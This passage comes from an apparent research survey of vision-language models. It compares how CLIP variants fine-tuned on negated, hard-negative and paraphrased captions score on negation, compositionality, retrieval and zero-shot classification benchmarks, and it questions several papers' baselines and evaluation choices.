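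A software mismatch might account for the rest. OpenAI's CLIP uses a fast approximation of a common activation function, the step that lets a network compute more than weighted sums. Running the same weights with the exact function gives slightly different values at every layer. Pokhrel, Anvekar and Sheshappanavar (2026) state in *Negation Through Affirmation* that they kept OpenAI's version. There is no direct evidence that a mismatch caused the low score in *Not Just What's There*, but such a mismatch can lower a baseline unnoticed.

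On Caltech101, the baseline differs in the other direction, with CLIP at 90.96%, well above the 81.5% to 82.6% that Singh and colleagues measured. The two papers may not have run the same test, since some evaluations leave out the dataset's category of background pictures and some average over classes instead of images. CoN-CLIP shows no gain over this higher baseline, which fits a pattern in Singh and colleagues' data, where it gained most on datasets on which CLIP had started unusually low. ImageNet is an exception, because CLIP started low there and CoN-CLIP did even worse.

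The CoN-CLIP weights may also differ. Several papers have tested CoN-CLIP and CLIP at the ViT-B/32 size, and their results often conflict:

| Test | Reported by | CLIP | CoN-CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary COCO search, recall@5 | Park and colleagues | 54.78% | 55.66% |
| Ordinary COCO search, recall@5 | *TNG-CLIP* | 54.76% | 51.91% |
| VALSE negation task | Park and colleagues | 70.97% | 71.72% |
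| VALSE negation task | *TNG-CLIP* | 65.16% | 74.15% |
| NegBench, COCO questions | Pokhrel and colleagues | 39.2% | 24.4% |
| NegBench, COCO questions | *TNG-CLIP* | 16.28% | 15.70% |

The papers in the first two rows report CLIP accuracies within 0.02 points of each other, so they almost certainly used the same test, but they disagree on whether CoN-CLIP is better or worse than CLIP. They probably used different CoN-CLIP weights or loaded them differently. Park and colleagues used the public checkpoints. *Not Just What's There* reports a CoN-CLIP trained on a small COCO dataset for another experiment, so its ImageNet figure could also come from a retrained model.

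The NegBench rows show how much the evaluation can affect a model's score. The original paper by Alhamoud and colleagues reports CLIP scores of both 39% and 16%, one in the main results and the other in an appendix. The scores may differ because NegBench has a fixed-template version and a reworded version of every question.

The results of Park and colleagues deserve more weight. They cover three model sizes with known checkpoints, their CLIP baselines are close to the expected values, and they match Singh and colleagues' finding that CoN-CLIP does not lose accuracy on ImageNet. But if *Not Just What's There* used the same code and prompts for both models, CoN-CLIP really was worse in that set-up, and its advantage depends on how one runs the test.

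The prompts explain much of the difference between the two positive results. Park and colleagues used prompts of the form "a photo of", apparently without averaging, while Singh and colleagues' ImageNet baselines match those for averaged templates. If so, averaging adds between 1.3 and 2.1 points for CLIP, but only 0.3 to 0.6 for CoN-CLIP:

| CLIP version | CLIP, one template | CLIP, averaged | CoN-CLIP, one template | CoN-CLIP, averaged |
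|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 62.02% | 63.36% | 63.08% | 63.36% |
| ViT-B/16 | 66.71% | 68.35% | 68.57% | 68.95% |
| ViT-L/14 | 73.44% | 75.51% | 75.38% | 75.93% |

With a single template, CoN-CLIP is about as accurate as plain CLIP with many. Further training seems to have made its class embeddings depend less on the sentence around the class name. This helps someone who writes only one prompt, but averaging over many templates gives almost the same benefit without any training. The gain probably doesn't come from negation, since NegationCLIP shows no such gain with the same prompts.

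### Why add-ons for a frozen CLIP cannot show transfer

CLIPGlasses leaves all of CLIP's weights unchanged and trains extra modules. One of them, called Lens, takes activations from CLIP's text encoder and predicts the embedding of whatever the sentence negates, such as "dog" in "no dog". Another, called Frame, predicts how strongly the negation should count, as a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. A small classifier decides whether the sentence contains a negation at all and sets $M$ to 1 if it does and to 0 if not. The final score is

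$$S = S_{\text{CLIP}} - M\,\lambda\,\max(S_{\text{neg}},\,0)$$

where $S_{\text{CLIP}}$ is CLIP's usual score for the image and sentence, and $S_{\text{neg}}$ is the image's score with the negated thing. A picture of a dog therefore loses points for "no dog". For "a photo of a dog", $M$ is 0 and the score is exactly CLIP's. If that holds for every class prompt, the ranking of the classes cannot change.

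CLIPGlasses scored 0.4 to 0.6 points below CLIP on ImageNet. The classifier probably detects negation in a few class prompts that have none, which lowers the scores of those classes. On Caltech101, the version trained on CC-Neg scored 0.01 points above CLIP, a difference of about one image.

The gain on negation is clearer, although the paper gives no CLIP baseline for it. Trained on CC-Neg, CLIPGlasses scored 96.56% on that dataset's test captions and 34.51% on NegBench's COCO questions. The paper reports 10.20% for NegCLIP on the same COCO questions, which matches the figure in Alhamoud and colleagues' appendix. CLIP scored 16.27% in that appendix, so CLIPGlasses probably gained about 18 points over CLIP.

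Pokhrel and colleagues got much larger gains, also with frozen encoders. They trained a small language model on 181,734 sentences, without images, to separate the negated part of a caption from the rest. For "a kitchen with no toaster", CLIP scores the picture against "a kitchen", and evidence of a toaster then lowers the score. With OpenAI's ViT-B/32, accuracy on NegBench's COCO questions rose from 39.3% to 78.7%, but only to 70.3% when the method scored each answer independently.

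They do not report zero-shot classification results. Their recall@5 for ordinary COCO captions is 54.8% with and without the method, because the method uses plain CLIP for captions without a negation.

These methods are useful for someone who wants to search with negated queries and keep an existing classifier. They do not change the embeddings of ordinary class prompts, so, like steering along a negation direction, they cannot be used to test whether learning negation improves classification.

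### TNG-CLIP and its eight "classification" datasets

TNG-CLIP retrains the text encoder, so it could show transfer. Its training captions apparently come from COCO, and it generates new negations in every epoch. For each picture, it finds the most similar picture in the batch, takes a noun from that picture's caption, and adds it to the original caption using one of 46 templates, such as "{caption} with no {obj}". It also pairs each picture with the complete negation of a caption from another picture. This takes far less computation than using a language model and adds only 2.5% to the training time. But the procedure doesn't check the pictures themselves, so a generated caption may negate something that is in the picture but not mentioned in its original caption.

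*TNG-CLIP* reports large gains on negation. With ViT-B/32, accuracy rose from 65.16% to 81.64% on VALSE and from 16.3% to 52.5% on NegBench's COCO questions. To check for damage to other abilities, the paper compares the model with CLIP on eight datasets in what it calls zero-shot image classification:

| Kind of dataset | Names |
|---|---|
| Pictures with captions | Flickr-8K, Flickr-30K, COCO |
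| Photographs of common objects | VOC2007 |
| Scenes | SUN397 |
| Facial expressions | FER2013 |
| Very small pictures of common things | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 |

The results appear only as bars in a chart of top-1 and top-5 accuracy. The captioning datasets pair each picture with several sentences instead of a single class, and the paper does not explain how accuracy was calculated for them. The results on these datasets are probably retrieval results. Elsewhere, the paper describes recall@5 on COCO captions as "Top-5 accuracy", so the chart may show how often the right match ranks first or in the top five.

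*TNG-CLIP* reports that its model beats CLIP on four datasets and takes this as a sign that learning negation can help with general tasks. Three of them are the captioning datasets. A model fine-tuned on COCO captions should get better at matching COCO captions, and Flickr captions are similar. The fourth is VOC2007, whose 20 object classes all appear in COCO. The other four datasets test classification on less familiar material, and the paper describes accuracy on them as similar to CLIP's.

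Even the gain on VOC2007 is weak evidence that learning negation helps, because there is no baseline trained on the same captions without the negations. The paper's stated purpose was to show that accuracy stays roughly stable, and its experiment does show this, but it doesn't show that negation training improves zero-shot classification.

### Better retrieval does not mean better classification

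Alhamoud and colleagues have the right kind of baseline, but they test retrieval and multiple-choice questions, not classification. They started from CC12M, which has about 10 million captioned web pictures. Llama 3.1 listed objects that each picture should contain or might plausibly lack, and an object detector checked the lists. Llama then wrote about 30 million captions that mention missing objects. A second set of 40 million captions has one true and three false captions per picture.

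They fine-tuned CLIP on the original CC12M captions, on the 30 million new ones, or on both new sets, and do not mention freezing either encoder. The false captions enter through an extra loss that rewards the model for picking the true caption out of four. The results on COCO were:

| Further training of CLIP | Ordinary captions, recall@5 | Negated captions, recall@5 | Multiple-choice questions |
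|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8% | 48.0% | 39.2% |
| Original CC12M captions | 58.8% | 54.5% | 34.7% |
| Captions with negations | 58.5% | 57.8% | 47.3% |
| Captions with negations, plus multiple choice | 54.2% | 51.9% | 54.4% |

Training on the original captions produced the whole gain in ordinary retrieval and about two thirds of the gain in retrieval with negated captions, but it made the model worse at the multiple-choice questions. Adding negations helped only with negated text.

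The multiple-choice loss then cancelled the gain in ordinary retrieval, even though its weight in the total loss was only 1%. The model trained with it was the best at negation but the worst at ordinary video search, where its recall@5 on MSR-VTT, a set of video clips, was 3.7 points below that of CLIP without further training. As with CoN-CLIP, comparison with a fair baseline shows that the general improvement came from further training, not from negation.

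*Omni-NegCLIP* also uses COCO retrieval as its only test of general ability. The model is trained on 188,246 examples from CC-Neg and on captions that truthfully mention a missing object. Training changes only the first six of the text encoder's 12 layers and the final projection, because early layers learned negation best when each layer was trained alone. This fits Quantmeyer and colleagues' finding that information about "no" moves on at around layer 4.

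With ViT-B/32, accuracy rose from 65.7% to 99.6% on CC-Neg and from 57.7% to 64.6% on NegRefCOCOg. COCO retrieval rose from 40.9% to 48.9%, which the paper presents as evidence that general ability was preserved or improved.

NegationCLIP shows that such a gain does not necessarily mean better classification. At the ViT-B/32 size, its recall@5 on COCO rose from 54.8% to 68.0%, while its ImageNet accuracy fell by one point.

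Omni-NegCLIP's training also includes a loss that could distort ordinary embeddings. It penalises the similarity between a picture's original caption and the version that mentions a missing object, although both are true. The penalty stops only when the scaled similarity falls to −0.9. With CLIP's usual multiplier of 100, that is a cosine of about −0.01, so the loss pushes the embeddings of two nearly identical sentences towards a right angle. Other parts of the training loss pull both captions towards the picture, and the balance between them could leave ordinary class prompts better or worse separated. The paper does not include the test with class prompts that would be needed to find out.

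## Training on hard negatives: the effect on paraphrases and on classification

Hard negatives include negated captions and captions that can be made false by swapping or replacing words. Models fine-tuned on these captions get better at rejecting them but usually get worse at zero-shot classification, and some also start to reject rewordings that don't change a caption's meaning.

### NegCLIP: training on swapped words

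Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) argued in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* that CLIP has little reason to learn word order. They shuffled all the words in COCO captions and used the shuffled captions as search queries. CLIP still ranked the right image in the top five for 42% of them, compared with 56% for the original captions. A model can therefore do fairly well at retrieval, the task that the contrastive loss trains, while ignoring word order.

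Their remedy, NegCLIP, is a ViT-B/32 CLIP model fine-tuned on COCO with two additions to each batch:

- **False captions.** A program swaps two nouns, adjectives, adverbs or phrases in each true caption. If a horse is eating and a zebra is drinking, the false caption has the zebra eating and the horse drinking.
- **Similar images.** For each image, the program adds one of its three nearest neighbours in the dataset, with that neighbour's true and false captions.

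For each image, the model must pick its true caption from all the true and false captions in the batch, as in the first term of CoN-CLIP's loss. The text-to-image half of the loss leaves out the false captions because no image matches them.

NegCLIP did much better than CLIP on ARO, a benchmark that Yuksekgonul and colleagues built to test relations, attributes and word order. Accuracy rose from 63% to 81% on relations such as "the horse is eating the grass", and from 62% to 71% on attributes. In a breakdown by relation, CLIP averaged 59%, a baseline fine-tuned on COCO without the hard negatives averaged 64%, and NegCLIP averaged 80%, so the hard negatives produced most of the gain. These averages count every relation equally, but 65% of the test cases use "to the left of" or "to the right of", and on those NegCLIP still scored 50%, the same as guessing.

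Yuksekgonul and colleagues also tested NegCLIP on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet and reported no substantial loss. Oh, Cho and colleagues (2024) later found small losses of 0.9 points on CIFAR-10, 1.9 on CIFAR-100 and 2.4 on ImageNet in *Preserving Multi-Modal Capabilities of Pre-trained VLMs for Improving Vision-Linguistic Compositionality*.

### Seventeen fine-tuned models and 21 classification tasks

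Oh and colleagues ran their own and other groups' models through the same tests. The composition score in the table below is an average over 11 benchmarks of how well a model understands combinations of words, including ARO and SugarCrepe. The classification score is the average over 21 zero-shot tasks. All the models start from OpenAI's ViT-B/32:

| Model | Fine-tuning data | Composition | Classification |
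|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | none | 46.1 | 57.1 |
| NegCLIP | COCO, 100,000 examples | 52.4 | 55.9 |
| CE-CLIP | COCO, 100,000 | 52.0 | 49.9 |
| GNM-CLIP | COCO, 100,000 | 47.5 | 56.3 |
| NegCLIP, retrained | COCO, 100,000 | 53.1 | 55.1 |
| FSC-CLIP | COCO, 100,000 | 54.2 | 55.7 |
| FSC-CLIP, LoRA | COCO, 100,000 | 53.6 | 55.6 |
| SVLC, rules | CC3M, 3 million | 51.2 | 54.9 |
| SVLC, rules and language model | CC3M, 3 million | 50.9 | 55.4 |
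| DAC-LLM | CC3M, 3 million | 54.7 | 51.1 |
| DAC-SAM | CC3M, 3 million | 55.0 | 51.9 |
| NegCLIP, retrained | CC3M, 100,000 | 54.0 | 52.6 |
| FSC-CLIP | CC3M, 100,000 | 53.2 | 53.5 |
| FSC-CLIP, LoRA | CC3M, 100,000 | 53.9 | 53.6 |
| CLoVe | LAION-COCO, 600 million | 51.6 | 51.0 |
| NegCLIP, retrained | LAION-COCO, 100,000 | 53.5 | 54.1 |
| FSC-CLIP | LAION-COCO, 100,000 | 53.5 | 55.3 |
| FSC-CLIP, LoRA | LAION-COCO, 100,000 | 54.2 | 55.9 |

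FSC-CLIP is Oh and colleagues' own method. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training small matrices added to the original weights, which stay fixed. CC3M and LAION-COCO consist of images from the web. *Contrasting Intra-Modal and Ranking Cross-Modal Hard Negatives to Enhance Visio-Linguistic Compositional Understanding* (2023) introduced CE-CLIP, which adds two losses to training on hard negatives. GNM-CLIP also uses generated images, and the two DAC models learn from several machine-written captions per image.

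All 17 fine-tuned models score higher than CLIP on composition and lower on classification. Chance variation is unlikely to explain the classification losses. When Oh and colleagues trained FSC-CLIP three times with different random seeds, the standard deviation of its classification score was about 0.3 points, and most of the losses are much larger.

However, the loss in classification is only weakly related to the gain in composition, with a correlation of −0.26 between the two scores across the 17 models. NegCLIP and CE-CLIP have almost the same composition score after training on the same kind of data, but CE-CLIP scores 6 points lower on classification. The training method matters more than how well the model learns to reject false captions.

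The averages also hide much larger losses on specialised categories:

| Model | ImageNet | Stanford Cars | Flowers102 | Oxford Pets | VOC2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 63.3 | 59.7 | 66.7 | 87.1 | 82.6 |
| NegCLIP | 60.9 | 54.0 | 62.3 | 85.4 | 84.4 |
| CE-CLIP | 49.9 | 35.3 | 47.2 | 66.0 | 83.1 |
| GNM-CLIP | 61.4 | 53.1 | 62.4 | 86.3 | 84.0 |
| DAC-LLM | 51.0 | 39.4 | 49.7 | 74.4 | 85.1 |
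| FSC-CLIP, LAION-COCO | 58.1 | 52.0 | 55.5 | 84.2 | 83.6 |

Every fine-tuned model in this table improved on the common classes of VOC2007, such as dogs and cars, and got worse at telling apart car models, flower species and pet breeds. The captions used for fine-tuning often mention a dog or a car but probably rarely name the breed or model, so fine-tuning may weaken the finer distinctions.

Models that started from better checkpoints lost more. After training on LAION-COCO, the retrained NegCLIP lost 3.0 points when it started from OpenAI's ViT-B/32, 4.4 from the larger ViT-B/16, and 3.8 from a ViT-B/32 pretrained on 12.8 billion examples. FSC-CLIP lost 1.8, 3.3 and 1.9 points from the same three checkpoints.

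Only one result in Oh and colleagues' study suggests that a model can improve at both classification and composition. They averaged the weights of CLIP and the LoRA version of FSC-CLIP in different proportions, and one mixture scored 58 on classification, about a point above CLIP, and 50 on composition. But they did not try the same averaging with a model fine-tuned without hard negatives, so the gain could come from the averaging itself.

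A mismatched activation function is one possible cause of the unusually low CLIP score in *Not Just What's There*. Oh and colleagues report that the code for NegCLIP, CE-CLIP and GNM-CLIP omitted the setting for the fast activation function that OpenAI's CLIP uses. They switched it on for their own tests. Such mismatches occur in this field, but this does not prove that one occurred in *Not Just What's There*.

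### Why rejecting near-identical captions may do damage

Suppose an image shows a brown dog holding a white frisbee. The usual hard-negative loss lowers the image's score with "a white dog holding a brown frisbee". This false caption names the right objects and has the same words as the true one, and CLIP gives the two almost the same embedding. Changing the text encoder to move the false caption away from the image therefore tends to move the true one away too, along with other sentences about dogs. The ordinary contrastive loss pulls the true caption back, but not necessarily to where it was. If some class names move more than others, the predicted classes change.

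FSC-CLIP tries to limit this in three ways. The first is a local loss, which compares individual words with parts of the image. For each word vector $t_w$, the method computes a weighted average $\hat v_w$ of the vectors for the image's patches, with more weight on the patches that resemble the word. It then adds up the matches:

$$S_{\text{local}} = \sum_{w} e^{\cos(\hat v_w,\, t_w)/\tau}$$

The loss rewards the model for giving the true caption a larger share of the total $S_{\text{local}}$ than its false versions. It acts mostly on the vectors for words and image patches, and affects the sentence embedding, which zero-shot classification uses, mainly through shared weights.

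The second change softens the labels. Each true caption comes with three false ones, and the usual target probabilities are 1 for the true caption and 0 for each false one. FSC-CLIP uses 0.985 and 0.005 instead, so pushing the false captions ever further away does not keep lowering the loss.

The third change, called focal loss, gives less weight to captions the model already gets right. It multiplies the loss on the true caption by $(1-p)^2$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigns to that caption. At $p$ = 0.5 the factor is 0.25, and at $p$ = 0.9 it is 0.01.

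Oh and colleagues tested these parts separately on LAION-COCO. "Global" is the usual loss on whole-sentence embeddings. The last column shows how often the model ranks a correct caption first for an image, averaged over three datasets:

| Hard-negative loss | Composition | Classification | Finding the caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, no fine-tuning | 46.1 | 57.1 | 60.0 |
| Global | 54.0 | 53.6 | 47.4 |
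| Local | 51.7 | 55.7 | 61.6 |
| Global and local | 54.4 | 52.6 | 46.9 |
| Global and local, focal | 54.2 | 54.2 | 53.1 |
| Global and local, soft labels | 53.9 | 53.8 | 51.7 |
| Global and local, focal, soft labels (FSC-CLIP) | 53.5 | 55.3 | 58.2 |
| Local, focal, soft labels | 50.2 | 55.9 | 63.2 |

All the fine-tuned models used the same kind of training data and the ordinary contrastive loss, so the differences between them must come from the hard-negative losses. Replacing the global loss with the local one recovers 2.1 of the 3.5 points lost in classification. The mildest version, in the last row, still scores 1.2 points below CLIP. Oh and colleagues did not fine-tune a model without a hard-negative loss, so further training alone may explain the remaining gap.

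### Accepting true captions as well as rejecting false ones

Kamath and colleagues suspected that the usual tests overstate what models learn from hard negatives, because the tests never check whether a model still accepts a harmless rewording. They took 56,191 examples from two existing benchmarks, each with a true caption and a hard negative, and added a hard positive, a rewording that is still true. In about half of the examples, the edit replaces a word or phrase. "Cutting board next to pan" becomes "cutting board near pan", which is true, or "cutting board far from pan", which is false. In the other half, the edit swaps parts of the caption. "The crouched cat and the open door" becomes "the open door and the crouched cat", which is true, or "the open cat and the crouched door", which is false.

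In the usual test, a model only has to score the original caption higher than the false one, so chance is 50%. In the stricter test, it must score both true captions higher than the false one, and chance is 33%. Kamath and colleagues call a model oversensitive on an example if it scores one true caption above the false one and the other below it.

| Model | Replacement, usual test | Replacement, stricter test | Replacement, oversensitive | Swap, usual test | Swap, stricter test | Swap, oversensitive |
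|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 61.6% | 46.8% | 23.2% | 60.5% | 49.6% | 21.7% |
| NegCLIP | 68.6% | 52.1% | 21.5% | 70.9% | 56.7% | 26.4% |
| SVLC | 76.6% | 44.5% | 39.9% | 72.4% | 61.6% | 20.8% |
| SVLC with paraphrases | 64.3% | 45.0% | 29.8% | 56.5% | 45.4% | 22.8% |
| DAC-LLM | 87.6% | 48.9% | 40.1% | 72.0% | 61.1% | 21.6% |
| DAC-SAM | 86.9% | 55.9% | 32.5% | 69.5% | 56.5% | 25.6% |

DAC-LLM beats CLIP by 26 points on the usual replacement test but by only 2 on the stricter one. The stricter test adds a caption, which lowers the chance level and explains part of the drop in every model's score. CLIP gets 23% of the way from chance to a perfect score on the usual test and 20% on the stricter one, so the added caption makes little difference to CLIP after adjusting for chance. DAC-LLM falls from 75% to 23% on the same measure.

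Some of the rewordings are odd because the replacements follow a fixed list, which turns "eating woman" into "ingesting woman" and "black socks" into "ebony socks". A model could fail on these because the words are rare in captions. People still ranked the captions correctly in 97% of a sample of replacement examples and in every swap example. Rare words cannot explain why DAC-LLM does so much worse than its score on the usual test would suggest, since CLIP was tested on the same sentences.

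### Detecting edits instead of meaning

Kamath and colleagues attribute the failures to hard-negative training data in which every edited caption is false. A model can reduce its loss by learning to recognise edited captions and giving them all a low score, without learning which edits change the meaning.

The average scores in the replacement test support this:

| Model | Original caption | Hard negative | Hard positive |
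|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.234 | 0.226 | 0.229 |
| DAC-LLM | 0.160 | 0.134 | 0.131 |
| CLIP trained on hard negatives and hard positives | 0.232 | 0.220 | 0.231 |

DAC-LLM lowers the score of the true paraphrase slightly more than the score of the false caption. It also scores the original captions much lower than CLIP does, which would be expected if training against false captions also lowers the scores of true ones.

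The model in the last row is Kamath and colleagues' repair. For each of 591,753 COCO captions, they generated a hard negative and had the language model Llama 2 write a hard positive. They fine-tuned one model on both kinds and another on the hard negatives alone:

| Training | Replacement, usual test | Replacement, stricter test | Replacement, oversensitive | Swap, stricter test | Swap, oversensitive |
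|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard negatives | 73.9% | 55.7% | 21.0% | 60.5% | 25.1% |
| Hard negatives and hard positives | 69.0% | 58.0% | 16.9% | 61.1% | 22.9% |

Adding hard positives made the model somewhat worse at rejecting false captions but better on the stricter test. The benefit was greatest for replaced attributes such as colours, where the model trained on both hard positives and hard negatives scored 67.7% on the stricter test, compared with 49.0% for CLIP. For replaced relations, it scored 51.9%, compared with 45.3%. Llama 2 reworded relations less often than attributes, but this does not seem to explain the difference. When Kamath and colleagues generated more reworded relations and trained on equal numbers of reworded relations and attributes, the results did not change significantly.

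Kamath and colleagues conclude that oversensitivity transfers from one kind of edit to another, but that tolerance of harmless edits does not. Their evidence that oversensitivity transfers is weak. Models trained on false replacements were oversensitive to swaps in 23.2% of cases on average, compared with 21.7% for CLIP, and two of the five models were slightly less oversensitive than CLIP. Models trained on false swaps were less oversensitive to replacements than CLIP.

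The second half of the claim has better support. A model trained on hard negatives and hard positives made only by replacing words was oversensitive to swaps in 26.5% of cases, more than CLIP. Learning that "holding" can become "grasping" apparently does not teach a model that a caption can list two objects in either order. A model trained only on swaps scored 51.6% on the stricter replacement test, well below the 58.0% of the model trained on both kinds of edit.

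Adding ordinary paraphrases, which may reword the whole sentence, to SVLC's training gave mixed results. Kamath and colleagues write that this clearly increased oversensitivity, but in their table oversensitivity fell from 39.9% to 29.8% on replacements and rose by only 2 points on swaps. The greater harm was to accuracy in rejecting false captions, which fell by 12 points on replacements and 16 on swaps.

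### CLIC: several true captions for every false one

*Advancing Compositional Awareness in CLIP with Efficient Fine-Tuning* introduced CLIC in 2025 to improve a model's handling of false captions and rewordings together. The method joins two random images side by side and trains the text encoder on five captions for the pair. With invented captions, it might join "A dog sleeps on a sofa" and "A red car stands by a fence". The five captions are:

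1. The first sentence of each image's description.
2. The same two sentences in the opposite order.
3. Another sentence from each description.
4. A further sentence from each description.
5. A false caption, made by exchanging one word between the first two sentences: "A car sleeps on a sofa. A red dog stands by a fence."

A hard-negative loss compares each of the four true captions with the false one, and another loss pulls captions 1 and 2 towards the same embedding. A model that only recognised unfamiliar wording would do badly, because the false caption is closer in wording to caption 1 than captions 3 and 4 are. Every second training step uses single images and the ordinary contrastive loss, to keep the model close to the original CLIP.

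The paper tested CLIC on SugarCrepe and on SugarCrepe++, which also includes reworded true captions:

| Model | SugarCrepe, replacements | SugarCrepe++, replacements | SugarCrepe++, swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 80.0% | 69.5% | 45.7% |
| NegCLIP | 85.4% | 70.5% | 56.4% |
| DAC-LLM | 89.4% | 53.7% | 32.2% |
| CoN-CLIP | 79.7% | 69.0% | 48.0% |
| CLIC, trained on LAION | 84.0% | 75.6% | 61.1% |
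| CLIC, trained on RedCaps | 84.8% | 76.0% | 61.5% |

DAC-LLM again scores best when the test includes only false captions, but it falls far below CLIP when the test includes a rewording. CLIC improves on CLIP in both cases. CoN-CLIP scores close to CLIP, so training on negation did little for paraphrase.

CLIC's gains do not extend to comparisons between texts when it is trained on RedCaps, a set of web pictures. On the text-only test of SugarCrepe++, this version scores 57.6% on replacements and 23.1% on swaps, slightly below CLIP's 60.5% and 25.9%. A version trained on COCO scores 79.4% and 47.2%.

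The paper's main evidence that CLIC avoids the usual trade-off is better retrieval. As with NegationCLIP, that does not guarantee better classification.

### The fine-tuned baseline does most of the damage

Two studies include the baseline that Oh and colleagues left out. Kamath and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on COCO captions without any hard negatives or hard positives. Patel, Kusumba and colleagues (2024), in *TripletCLIP*, also report a plainly fine-tuned CLIP, alongside a NegCLIP and their own method, which adds generated images to match the false captions. The figures are ImageNet accuracy for ViT-B/32:

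| Further training | Kamath and colleagues | Patel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 63.3% |
| Ordinary captions | 53.2% | 50.0% |
| With hard-negative captions | 50.4% | 48.9% |
| With hard-negative captions and hard positives | 49.9% | – |
| With hard-negative captions and images | – | 45.9% |

In both studies, ordinary fine-tuning causes at least three quarters of the total drop in classification performance. Hard-negative captions account for a further 2.8 points in one study and 1.1 in the other. Kamath and colleagues describe their models in the main text as not losing overall performance, but they acknowledge the drop in classification in the appendix.

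Their model trained on both hard negatives and hard positives is a direct test of whether robustness helps classification. It is better than the plain baseline at rejecting false captions and accepting true rewordings, but its ImageNet accuracy is 3.3 points lower. On VTAB, a set of 20 other classification tasks, it averages 33.2%, compared with 34.7% for the baseline and 39.0% for CLIP. The hard positives made little difference to classification, lowering ImageNet accuracy by 0.6 points and raising the VTAB average by 0.8.

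The training recipe can affect accuracy more than hard negatives do. The original NegCLIP scored 60.9% on ImageNet in Oh and colleagues' tests, 12 points higher than the NegCLIP in *TripletCLIP*. The latter was probably retrained, since the two papers' scores for other groups' released models differ by at most 0.4 points. Comparing models trained with different recipes therefore reveals little about the effect of hard negatives.

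### TripletCLIP: hard negatives from the start of training

Patel and colleagues got the opposite result when they trained from scratch. They started with CC3M (2.6 million pairs) and CC12M (8.6 million) and replaced the noisy original captions with LaCLIP's reworded ones. They then used the language model Mistral 7B to write one false version of each caption, and the image generator SDXL-turbo to make a picture matching it. For example, "small peony in the garden" became "large peony in the greenhouse".

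If $X$ and $Y$ are the real images and their captions, and $X'$ and $Y'$ the generated images and false captions, the loss is

$$L = L_{\text{NegCLIP}}(X, Y, Y') + L_{\text{NegCLIP}}(X', Y', Y)$$

The first term is NegCLIP's loss, with $Y'$ as the hard negatives. The second term treats the false caption as the true caption of the generated image and the original caption as the hard negative. As in CoN-CLIP, the model therefore learns from images that match an edited caption as well as from images that don't.

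Patel and colleagues trained every model with the same architecture and settings and adjusted the number of steps so that each saw the same number of image-text pairs:

| Training | SugarCrepe, CC3M | ImageNet, CC3M | SugarCrepe, CC12M | ImageNet, CC12M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaCLIP captions only | 54.1% | 3.8% | 63.5% | 19.7% |
| With hard negatives from the real data | 53.9% | 5.8% | – | – |
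| With generated images only | 56.3% | 4.5% | – | – |
| With rule-based false captions (NegCLIP) | 57.2% | 4.7% | 68.0% | 20.2% |
| With Mistral's false captions | 61.7% | 3.8% | 72.9% | 19.1% |
| With Mistral's false captions and generated images (TripletCLIP) | 63.5% | 7.3% | 74.5% | 23.3% |

TripletCLIP gains about 3.5 points on ImageNet whether it is trained on CC3M or CC12M. Its average over 18 classification tasks, including ImageNet, rises from 19.1% to 20.8% with CC12M. For CC3M, the paper reports a rise from 11.6% to 12.3%, but its results on the individual tasks average 13.9%. The 12.3% is probably a copying error, because it is also the average for the model trained with real hard negatives.

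Learning to reject false captions does not explain these gains. Training on Mistral's false captions alone raised SugarCrepe accuracy by 8 to 9 points but left ImageNet accuracy unchanged or slightly lower. Hard negatives from the real data raised ImageNet accuracy by 2 points without improving SugarCrepe accuracy, so a model can evidently improve at one task without improving at the other.

The generated images account for the improvement, and they also double the number of distinct image-text pairs, which matters for such small datasets. With batches of 1,024 and at least 90,000 steps, a model trained on CC3M alone trains on every image about 35 times. TripletCLIP trains on each real image about half as often and uses generated images for the rest of its training.

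Another experiment controls for the amount of data. Patel and colleagues trained LaCLIP on 3 to 6 million real pairs from CC12M and compared it with TripletCLIP trained on half as many real pairs, with generated pairs making up the rest. TripletCLIP did better on SugarCrepe and retrieval but only matched LaCLIP on ImageNet. Generated pairs therefore helped classification about as much as the same number of additional real pairs. This is useful when real data is scarce, but it isn't evidence that hard negatives help classification beyond supplying more data. A more direct test would be to train on the same generated pairs with the ordinary contrastive loss.

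TripletCLIP improves classification when used in pretraining but worsens it in fine-tuning, probably because the models start from such different points. OpenAI's CLIP has already learned from 400 million pairs, so a small new dataset teaches it little about new classes and can disrupt what it has learned. A model trained from scratch has no earlier learning to disrupt, and at 4% or 20% accuracy on ImageNet, it can benefit from almost any additional images.

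Much of the benefit of hard negatives seems to go to the image encoder. Patel and colleagues froze one of CLIP's pretrained encoders and trained the other from scratch on CC3M. When only the image encoder was trained, TripletCLIP beat LaCLIP by 7.0 points on ImageNet and 10.4 on SugarCrepe. When only the text encoder was trained, it beat LaCLIP by 3.0 points on ImageNet but scored 1.5 points lower on SugarCrepe.

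## Training on reworded captions

Fine-tuning CLIP on paraphrases makes its search results more consistent but barely changes its ImageNet accuracy. Training a model from scratch on reworded captions can raise accuracy by several points, though the gain probably comes from more varied training text rather than from learning that different wordings mean the same thing.

### ParaCLIP: fine-tuning on two paraphrases per caption

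ParaCLIP is a CLIP model with a text encoder fine-tuned on paraphrased web captions. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Fine-tuning CLIP Text Encoders with Two-step Paraphrasing*. Web captions often contain product codes and stray punctuation that people would not type into a search box, so a language model rewrote each caption twice:

- **Caption:** "Reversible Cake Plate / Chip & Dip - Christmas Mistletoe"
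- **First paraphrase, in plainer language:** "Christmas Mistletoe Reversible Cake Plate and Chip & Dip"
- **Second paraphrase, avoiding the words of the first:** "A cake plate and chip & dip set that can be flipped over", and so on

ChatGPT paraphrased the first 300,000 captions in both steps for about $130. LLaMA, an open language model with 7 billion parameters, was trained on those paraphrases and generated the rest. The resulting dataset has 5 million examples from LAION-400M, each with an image, its caption and two paraphrases.

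Let $I$ be the images in a batch, $T$ their captions, and $T'$ and $T''$ the first and second paraphrases. If $C(A, B)$ is the contrastive loss for matching each item in $A$ to its partner in $B$, ParaCLIP's loss is

$$L = C(I, T'') + C(T, T') + C(T', T'')$$

The first term keeps the text embeddings close to the matching images. The other two terms compare texts only with other texts, pulling different wordings of one caption together and pushing other captions away. The image encoder stays frozen, and training is a single pass through the data at a very low learning rate.

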